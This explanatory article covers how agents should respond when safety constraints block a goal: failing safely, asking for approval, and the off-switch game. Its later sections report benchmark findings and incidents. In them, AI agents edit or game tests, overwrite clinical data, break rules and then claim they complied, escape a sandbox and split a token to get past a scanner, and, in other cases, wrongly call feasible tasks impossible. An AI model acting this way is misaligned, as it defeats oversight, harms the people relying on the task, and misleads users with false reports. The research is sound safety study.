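Searching for the lowest total penalty makes errors in the penalties worse. If some penalties are too high and others too low, the planner tends to choose a violation whose penalty is too low, and with more options it is more likely that one of them has a penalty that is far too low. Rechecking only the chosen option's penalty would catch many of these errors. An agent can also report how far a penalty would have to change to alter the choice. For example, "I would delete the logs and the compiler, unless the logs are worth more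 than 15 to you" is more useful than the total penalty of 10 alone.

### Small violations that add up

A penalty that is right for a single task may be wrong when it applies to a hundred tasks. Suppose the logs cover the last 90 days, each task lets the agent delete the oldest three days for a penalty of 1, and every other way of freeing the space has a penalty of at least 2. Deleting logs has the lowest penalty every time. If no new logs arrive, none are left after 30 tasks, although the user never agreed to drop C3.

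The methods above don't prevent this, because they measure violations within a single plan. Reyes Castro and colleagues, for example, calculate the level of unsafety for one trajectory, so if a car drives briefly on the wrong side on every trip, its violations on earlier trips aren't counted.

An agent can avoid the problem by keeping a running total of the days of logs already deleted. The initial state of each new task would include this total, and a hard constraint would limit it. The penalty for deleting a day of logs could also rise as fewer remain, since the last three days are probably worth more to the user than the first three.

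### When two constraints protect the same thing

Adding up penalties assumes that the harm from one violation doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the user also keeps a copy of the logs on a second computer, and a fifth constraint protects that copy. Losing only one copy would do little harm, so the user gives each constraint a penalty of 5. The planner then assigns a penalty of 10 to losing both, even though that would destroy the logs for good. Safety measures often come in pairs so that one still works if the other fails.

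The opposite error occurs when several constraints describe the same harm. If the user had written the rule about the logs in four overlapping versions, each with a penalty of 5, deleting the logs would break all four. Including the compiler, the total penalty would be 25, and the agent would upload the photos instead, only because the user had repeated a rule. A single switch for all four versions would fix this.

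The user could set a separate penalty for every combination of violations, but 20 constraints have more than a million combinations. For the two copies of the logs, it is simpler to add a hard constraint that at least one must exist, which is how C1 already protects the photos. The penalty of 5 then only has to reflect how bad it is to lose one copy while the other survives.

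## Deciding whether to fail, ask for help or relax

A planner can find the smallest relaxation, but that doesn't give the agent permission to use it. An agent that has proved its task unsolvable can stop short of the goal, ask a person for help, or break a constraint without asking. The choice depends mainly on who may waive the constraint and whether the agent can reach that person in time.

### Failing safely

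Failing is the right response when nobody the agent can reach is allowed to waive the constraint or change the situation. Suppose the full disk is in a work laptop, and C3, which protects the logs, comes from the employer's auditors. The user may badly want the package, but only the auditors can withdraw the rule, so asking the user to approve deleting the logs would be inviting them to break it.

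The agent also has to stop somewhere safe. This is easy on the disk, where nothing changes while the agent waits. It is harder for a car in a moving lane or a robot arm holding a hot pot over someone's lap. Classical planning leaves this problem out because it assumes that the state changes only when the agent acts. In a changing environment, the agent needs a state in which it can wait indefinitely, and before each action it should check that it could still reach such a state afterwards. That check is a safety constraint too, so it can make more tasks unsolvable.

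Even when an agent is only managing a disk, it can be bad to stop partway through a task. For example, if the user has authorized a temporary upload of the photos and the installation then crashes, the agent should download the photos and delete the server's copy before it reports failure.

A failed task can still produce something useful, such as the program without its sample data, as long as the agent says plainly what is missing. But a step that only prepares for the goal, such as clearing the cache, does the user little good if the package still doesn't fit. The agent should therefore finish proving whether the goal is achievable before it deletes anything.

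### Asking, or relaxing with prior authority

Asking for help makes sense when a person can change the situation or has authority over the constraint. These may be different people. A colleague in the room can plug in a drive but can't authorize sending the photos to an outside server.

Relaxing a constraint without asking is defensible only if someone with authority agreed to it in advance, for example by writing "when the disk is full, you may delete logs older than 30 days". The agent is then obeying a weaker constraint. A planner's penalties for violating constraints count as such permission only if the person who set them knew that the agent would act on them.

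A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the goal is worth 100, asking costs 5, and the person approves with probability 0.6. An approved violation does no harm, but an unauthorized one does 400 of harm with probability q. The expected values are:

- asking: 0.6 · 100 − 5 = 55
- failing: 0
- relaxing: 100 − 400q

Relaxing beats failing if q is below 0.25, but it beats asking only if q is below 0.1125. In general, for a goal worth G, an asking cost c, an approval probability p and a harm H, relaxing beats asking when

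q < ((1 − p)G + c) / H.

The approval probability and q are connected, because people often refuse for a reason. If the person refused exactly the harmful violations, q would be 0.4 and relaxing would yield −60. For q to be below 0.1125, at least 72% of the refusals would have to be of harmless violations. An agent that relaxes on these numbers therefore assumes that the person would usually be wrong to refuse.

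### Why the agent should distrust its own estimate

The agent estimates q from its model, which often omits the reason for a constraint. Its model of the disk records that the logs take up 2 GB but not that the auditors need them next week, so deleting them looks harmless.

Suppose the model gives q = 0.02, but there is a 20% chance that the constraint has a reason the model leaves out, in which case a violation does harm 60% of the time. Then

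q = 0.8 · 0.02 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.136

and asking is better. The agent has no data from which to estimate the 20% or the 60%. It does know that someone took the trouble to write the rule. Picking the constraint with the lowest estimated harm also magnifies errors, just as it does with penalties.

When a goal is valuable enough, relaxing the constraint scores higher than asking, which seems to justify an exception for emergencies. Suppose the package is a security patch, an attacker is already probing the machine, and the user is on a plane. If the goal is worth 1,000, relaxing yields at least 600 whatever q is, while asking would yield only 595 even if the agent could reach the user. But an agent that overrates its goal tenfold will also never ask. The same model that estimates q also produces the claims that there is an attack, that nobody can answer and that no safe alternative exists. An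 intruder who wanted the logs gone could also fake the emergency.

The argument does show that a constraint without exceptions can have bad consequences. The remedy is for people to write the exceptions beforehand, as engineers do when they rank traffic rules so that a car may cross a line to get past an obstacle. Nobody will foresee every emergency, so an agent that never makes its own exceptions will sometimes fail to prevent harm. That risk seems acceptable on a home computer, where most emergencies can wait until a person answers, but is harder to accept in a moving vehicle.

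### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a well-known game-theoretic argument for deferring to people. It considers a robot that tries to maximize value for a person without knowing exactly what the person values. The robot can carry out an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. The action has an unknown value U for the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

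A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the earlier calculation with q = 0.1, U is 100 with probability 0.9 and −300 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 60 on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 · 100 = 90. Subtracting 5 for asking leaves 85, which is still well above 60. If the person refuses only harmful violations, relaxing beats asking only when q is below about 0.017. The earlier threshold of 0.1125 was high because the person in that calculation refused so often.

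The result depends on the person's answers tracking U. If the answers are random, waiting is just a mixture of acting and stopping, and it can't beat the better of the two. For people who make some mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting pays more when the robot is unsure and the person's answers depend strongly on U. It pays less when the robot is confident and the person often overrules it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

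The game covers a single decision, asking carries no penalty, and the person's answer is the robot's only source of information. Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking and another for overseeing, and gives each side private information. It builds on a design from *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can't override a "play", so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

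The argument gives the agent a reason to ask only while it is unsure. An agent certain that the person is about to make a mistake has no reason in this game to defer, and its certainty may come from the same incomplete model as its estimate of q. A rule about authority avoids this problem because it lets the owner of the photos decide what happens to them, whether or not the agent expects a good decision.

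### Grounds for refusing an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for a robot to accept an instruction:

1. It knows how to do what the person asks.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to obey this person.
5. Doing it violates no norm.

Most robots of the time could refuse only for lack of knowledge or ability. Compiling safety constraints into a planner can leave it with the same limitation. Once "never upload" is a precondition like any other, a failure caused by the rule looks like a lack of ability. If the agent then reports that it can't do the task, rather than that it isn't allowed to, the user won't learn that someone could waive the rule.

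Briggs and Scheutz's program also distinguishes roles. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can assign some goals. An agent could keep a similar list of who may waive each constraint.

In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface, and a person tells it to walk forward. It refuses because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and it refuses again because walking is unsafe. When the person promises to catch it and gives the order again, it walks. The promise made the action safe, much as a copy of the photos on a drive would make it safe to delete them from the disk, although the robot has to trust the promise, while the disk agent can check the drive. Briggs and Scheutz describe this as a proof of concept and had not yet tested it with users. Briggs, Williams and colleagues return to the subject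 in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* and also consider how a robot should phrase a refusal.

### Finding someone to ask, and knowing when

A mobile robot may need a person to press an elevator button when nobody is there. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, argue that the robot should plan for this. It can wait by the elevator, or travel to an office and bring someone back, which takes time and interrupts that person's work. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that asking too often annoys people and asking too rarely leaves tasks undone. They used an online study to model how a person's helpfulness depends on both the person and the situation. A passer-by who can press a button usually has no authority to waive a safety constraint.

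*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for deciding when a robot should ask for help. KnowNo has a language model propose four next steps, adds "none of these", and has the model assign a probability to each option. It keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

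The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The researchers label the correct option in 400 example situations and score each situation as 1 minus the probability the model gave to that option. In the basic version, for a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st lowest score (401 · 0.85, rounded up). The robot keeps each option whose score is no higher than the threshold. In new situations of the same kind, the kept options include the correct one at least 85% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often.

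The table shows results for a robot arm that sorted toy food to match preferences, given only partial information about them, with a target of 75%. The simple threshold uses the model's probabilities without calibrating them.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple threshold | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

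KnowNo needed less help than the simple threshold to succeed about as often, but it still interrupted someone in nearly every trial. Its guarantee also requires the person to answer faithfully.

Calibration lets a robot detect when it is unsure which action the person wants. An agent that has proved its goal unsolvable may have no such doubt. If "delete the photos" were the only option above its threshold, KnowNo would carry it out without asking. An agent with safety constraints therefore needs to ask whenever its plan would break one, however confident it is.

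### Approval without reading

Asking protects people only if they consider the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check.

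Put into the calculation with q = 0.1, these figures change the answer. If the person approves 97% of harmless violations and stops only 13.6% of harmful ones, asking yields

0.9 · 0.97 · 100 − 0.1 · 0.864 · 300 − 5 ≈ 56

compared with 85 for a careful person and 60 for not asking at all. The two percentages come from different groups of people, so this is only an illustration. It is a reason to ask in a way that gets people to read, since skipping the question would leave the decision to an agent whose estimate of q is unreliable.

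There is also independent evidence from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed over a million reminders shown to 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the following months, so the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than how long people have been seeing them.

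Fewer prompts may not be enough to improve oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. People who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of this overreach. Those who set standing rules beforehand saw fewer prompts (10.9 instead of 18) but blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Granting authority in advance works only if people decide in advance what to allow, and most of these participants put that decision off. Yan did not assign all the participants at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

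The content of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned off prompts altogether, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Even a clear description of one action can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, someone who has forgotten that there is no other copy will see no harm in the request "Delete the photos from the disk?"

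Users seem to pay more attention to whole plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although some of them may just want a better plan. An agent with a proof that its task is unsolvable can make good use of this attention, because it can work out all the options first and then ask one question.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rule for when a blocked agent should stop trying. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks the agent, it first looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks a person, or the program ends if nobody is available. A planner that has proved there is no safer way can ask immediately.

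The same document reports that the check let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated an earlier, narrower approval as covering the new action. Agents can also interpret refusals too narrowly. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal, which feels like overreach when the person objected to the goal and not just to the particular step.

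### A decision procedure

For an agent whose constraints block its goal, this suggests the following steps:

1. Get to a state in which it is safe to wait.
2. If the planner's answer is "unknown", say so and offer to search for longer. Don't claim that a constraint has to go.
3. If the task is unsolvable even without the constraints, report that. Relaxing them wouldn't help.
4. If someone with authority has already allowed this particular violation, go ahead within those limits and record it.
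5. Otherwise, look for a person who can change the situation or waive a constraint. Ask once, with all the options together, and leave out any constraint that this person may not waive.
6. Treat silence as a refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if nobody responds, and that the request say so.
7. If the person approves a plan, carry out only that plan. If the facts change, plan again and ask again.
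8. If the person refuses or nobody can help, deliver any safe partial result and stop.

### A report for the full disk

The agent could send the following message to the owner of the full disk, assuming the owner set all four constraints and may waive them. The message starts with the question that is easiest to answer, and lists changes that break no constraint before any relaxation.

| Part | Text |
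|---|---|
| Verdict | I haven't installed the package. There is no way to install it that follows all four of your rules. I haven't changed anything on your disk. |
| Evidence | The package needs 4 GB. Under your rules I can delete only the cache, which frees 1 GB. A separate program has checked the proof. It is based on the files and actions I know about, so tell me if I have missed something. |
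| Conflict | I may not destroy the photos or upload them, so they have to stay on the disk. If I could also delete the logs, I would still be 1 GB short. With the compiler instead, I would be 2 GB short. |
| Changes that break no rule | Do you already have a copy of the photos on a drive of your own? If not, could you make one? Once I have checked the copy, I can clear the cache, delete the photos from this disk and install the package. |
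| Exceptions you could make | (a) Delete both the logs and the compiler. The photos stay, but I can't restore the logs or the compiler. (b) Move the photos to an outside server. You keep the photos, but someone else will have a copy, and deleting it later may not undo that. (c) Delete the photos. There is no other copy, so you would lose them for good. |
| If you don't answer | I will leave everything as it is. |

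If the logs belonged to the employer's auditors, the agent would leave option (a) out of the user's report and could instead name the auditors as the people to ask.

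## What language-model agents do when a constraint blocks the goal

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a task in ordinary words, together with a program that lets it use tools, such as a command line, until it stops. Such an agent could work on the full-disk problem, with the four safety constraints written into its instructions.

In a classical planner, a compiled constraint rules out any plan that contains a forbidden upload. For a language-model agent, "never upload the photos" is only a sentence in the instructions. The upload command still works, so the constraint holds only as long as the model follows it.

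A language model also can't back up a claim that a task is unsolvable. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) notes that language models are not guaranteed to return only valid plans or to find a plan whenever one exists. An answer of "impossible" therefore doesn't show whether the constraints really conflict with the goal or the model missed a plan.

### Recognizing that a task is impossible

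In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) made the goals of 100 small Blocksworld tasks unachievable by adding a condition to each. They gave the tasks to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. It identified 27 as unsolvable. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it returned a full but necessarily incorrect plan. When the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with random strings, it identified only 16 as unsolvable. Earlier models had almost never identified any.

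The prompt's wording may have lowered these figures. The prompt, which appears in the companion paper *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), requests a sequence of actions and adds, "Do not provide anything else in your answer." It does not mention that there may be no plan. If all 19 empty plans were attempts to report that no plan exists, the model recognized 46 of the 100 problems as unsolvable.

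*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models, each in nine setups, on 50 tasks described in ordinary words. Ten tasks were unsolvable, and the models could explicitly answer "unsolvable". The study checked every action against a formal model that the language models couldn't see. In 360 attempts at the unsolvable tasks, the models recognized that the task was unsolvable 32 times (8.9%). The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which were old by then, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

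Some of the setups planned everything in advance, and others acted step by step. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance but at most 40% when acting step by step. An acting agent could have retrieved the task description, planned everything and then carried out the plan, so the environment doesn't explain the gap. The agents mostly acted without inspecting the current state. In the full-disk example, an agent that works this way might notice the conflict only after deleting the logs.

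Newer models do better when an essential tool is missing, though they still often carry on. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three strong models solve a set of tasks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This gave 1,036 tasks that were supposed to be unsolvable, or "infeasible", as researchers on agents usually say. Some might still have been solvable without those tools, so the researchers had people check a sample of 283 tasks, and about 94% were infeasible.

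Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 54.6% and the small Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Some models produced correct answers without the tools they needed. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had memorized parts of the datasets.

Researchers agree less on what counts as infeasible for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) includes instructions that contradict themselves, such as clicking the delete button to save a file, and instructions that don't fit the screen, such as clicking the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the agent should stop instead of picking another button. *CURA* (2026) instructs agents to treat a task as infeasible if the specified application can't do it, even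 if a workaround exists, because an agent with internet access and a programming language can get around most obstacles. As in classical planning, whether a task is unsolvable depends on which actions the agent may use.

### Breaking a rule to finish the task

An agent may also notice the conflict and break the rule. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They either changed one expected result, for example from 4 to 5, or added a second test that required 5 where the first required 4. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to modify them. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

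On realistic tasks with many files, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected result had been changed and in 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one changed result, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and used cleverer methods, such as writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that would compare as equal to any text.

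These rates could be too high or too low because some of the benchmark's altered test files were broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reused the benchmark, dropped 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other because of problems such as test files that didn't compile. An agent that repaired a broken file and then passed would count as a cheat, while one that gave up would count as honest.

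*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which the agent's instructions include an ethical, legal or safety rule and the task sets a performance target. A 2026 revision includes results for newer models. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' lab results as "data entry errors" and overwrote them all.

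In one version of each scenario the agent is told to meet the target, and in the other it is told only how much depends on meeting it. Four language models judged the runs. The table shows four of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Same figure for its predecessor | Violations the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 1.3% | None to judge |
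| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 6.3% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 55.6% | 31 of 35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 40.0% | 46 of 49 |

The increases for GPT and Grok are too large to be due to chance, but the changes for Claude and Gemini could be. The last column suggests that few of the violations came from ignorance of the rules, since the models usually judged their own actions wrong when they saw them afterwards.

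*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for safety constraints. It has 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organizations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools. In each scenario, the agent can't both complete the task and keep a rule. The person who assigned the task has no authority to waive the rule, and everyone who might approve an exception is away. The agent can do most of the work and then stop, or break the rule and finish.

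Lee and colleagues varied where the agent finds the rule. In one version it is in an internal document that the task points to, and in another the user states it. They also ran every task with and without "persistence", which meant an instruction to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. The reminders stated that they did not come from the user. These are the average violation rates for 12 models with publicly available weights:

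| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The models varied enormously. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 violated it in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. In one run, a research payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent tried to sign as somebody else, but the tool rejected this, so the agent stopped and reported the missing signature. After the second reminder, it noted that the emergency payment option was only for payments the bank had returned, and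 then used it anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders.

After violating a constraint, the agents often claimed in their final reports that they had complied. Summed across all 12 models, this happened in 60 of the 178 violations in the judged sample. A user who relied only on the agent's report would miss these violations.

Two other benchmarks also found frequent violations. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave security-testing agents 30 tasks with a stated limit on which systems they could touch. An automatic check found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. When a language model also read the transcripts, the estimates rose to between 13.3% and 65.6%. More capable models were not reliably better or worse at staying within the limit. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, reports that current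 frontier models are still highly prone to cheating.

### What developers have seen in their own use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results.

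In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later, stating that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access with new tests, further training and a monitor that reviews entire sessions.

Lee and colleagues cite a more serious incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026, involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks, and they turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve, some of which were impossible.

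In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, but a developer can't assume that the next version will keep that improvement. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke rules more than three times as often as its predecessor.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

One simple remedy is to let the agent report that a task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task, which ended the run and flagged it for a person. On the contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, both OpenAI models. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) objects that the benchmark didn't count these stops separately, so an agent that stopped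 deliberately got the same score as one that tried honestly and failed.

The option only helps an agent that has noticed the conflict. The models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could answer "unsolvable" but almost never did, probably because the conflict was hidden in the interaction of many actions rather than in two lines of a test file. Having one model plan and another carry out the plan may help agents notice the conflict. When Cheng and colleagues split the work this way, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell from 54.6% to 17.5%.

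The wording and placement of a constraint also affect whether agents follow it. A strict prompt that told the agent to stop if it found flawed tests lowered GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but a similar change lowered it only from 66% to 54% on the realistic tasks. In the study by Lee and colleagues, having the user state the rule made a larger difference than removing the pressure to finish. But the user's version also specified which items the rule covered, so the agent had less to work out. An organization with hundreds of rules can't repeat them all in every request, and it may not know which one will matter.

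### Using a classical planner as a checker

A checker can step through a language model's plan and reject it if any action is not applicable, the goal is not reached, or a constraint is violated. Valmeekam and colleagues found that combining o1 models with external checkers improved the models' results and guaranteed that every accepted plan was correct. On an unsolvable task, such a checker would reject every plan the model proposed.

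It would not show that the task is unsolvable, though. The system needs a planner that can prove that, preferably with a certificate. This can be quick when a formal model exists. In the same study, Fast Downward solved all 600 standard Blocksworld tasks in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview solved 97.8% and took about 40 seconds each.

The obstacle is that someone has to write the formal model. A language model could draft one for the disk, but an error in the draft would make the proof worthless. The clinical trial would be harder to model. A planner could easily prove that 30 eligible patients are fewer than 50, but only if its model barred the agent from changing the lab results. An agent willing to overwrite lab results could also leave that restriction out of the model it writes.

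### Enforcing constraints outside the model

Developers can instead make violations impossible, as compilation does for a planner. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still write programs that gave special answers to particular tests.

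External limits fail where they leave another route open. The tools in the study by Lee and colleagues correctly rejected a forged signature but accepted the emergency option. In 52 of the 178 judged violations, the agent took such an exception after the tool had blocked the normal route. OpenAI's sandbox and scanner failed in much the same way.

A compiler can protect the photos because the planning model lists every action and its effects. An agent with a command line has no such list. It can delete a file with any of dozens of commands, or write a program that does it. So enforcement has to protect the photos themselves, not just block particular commands. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the photos, and the agent can't change its own permissions, it doesn't matter which command it tries.

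Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. Language models that read the transcripts detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*, but only 42–65% on the realistic tasks. OpenAI replayed past incidents with its new monitor and reports, without giving rates, that the monitor caught considerably more misconduct and that everything it missed was of low severity.

### Calling a feasible task impossible

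Training or instructing agents to stop more readily could make them stop when they shouldn't. In the tests with random names, o1-preview called 69 of the 600 solvable tasks (11.5%) impossible and correctly identified 16 of the 100 unsolvable ones, so 81% of its 85 claims of impossibility were false. At the same rates, if only one task in a hundred had been unsolvable, about one claim in 70 would have been right. With the ordinary names, it made no false claims. The systems tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made one false claim in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, so at the time of these tests, missing a real conflict was the more common error.

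If a benchmark includes only impossible tasks, an agent that always stops gets a perfect score, even if it is too cautious. Lee and colleagues therefore added versions without the rule, in which the agent should go ahead. The model gpt-oss-20b acted least often on these, so some of its apparent obedience was failure to do the work. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the two models that stopped most often on infeasible tasks also solved the fewest feasible ones. They may have been too cautious or less capable. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

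If an agent wrongly claims that a goal is impossible, a single valid plan refutes the claim. Correcting this error is easier than replacing a false plan with a proof that no plan exists. Where a formal model exists, it makes sense to run a planner before passing a claim of impossibility on to the user.

### What contrived tests can show

Researchers deliberately built the conflict into all these benchmarks, which makes them good for comparisons. For example, Lee and colleagues changed only the persistence or the position of the rule, so they could attribute the difference in violations to that change. The tests also show that agents sometimes break rules they have read and can state.

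Benchmark results can't show how often deployed agents violate constraints to reach a goal, and Li and colleagues say so about their own benchmark. Results also depend heavily on small details of the scenario. In two of their scenarios, which required checking almost the same kind of statistics, models falsified data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but because these covered only 40 scenarios, the data are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% of scenarios like these.

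The number of violations in practice also depends on how often a goal and a rule conflict, which none of these benchmarks measures. If they conflicted in one task out of 500 and an agent broke the rule in 21% of those cases, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would have about four violations a day.

People sometimes set impossible tasks by accident. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 programming tasks that every agent had failed. Of these, 14 had a faulty reference solution or check, four could be passed only by exploiting a flaw, and for 21 nobody had established whether a solution existed. If benchmark designers can set impossible tasks without noticing, ordinary users surely do too.

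Contrived tests can also make agents look safer than they are. Lee and colleagues did not test proprietary models or models trained specifically for long autonomous work. OpenAI's long-running model had that training, and the company's existing tests had missed its failures.
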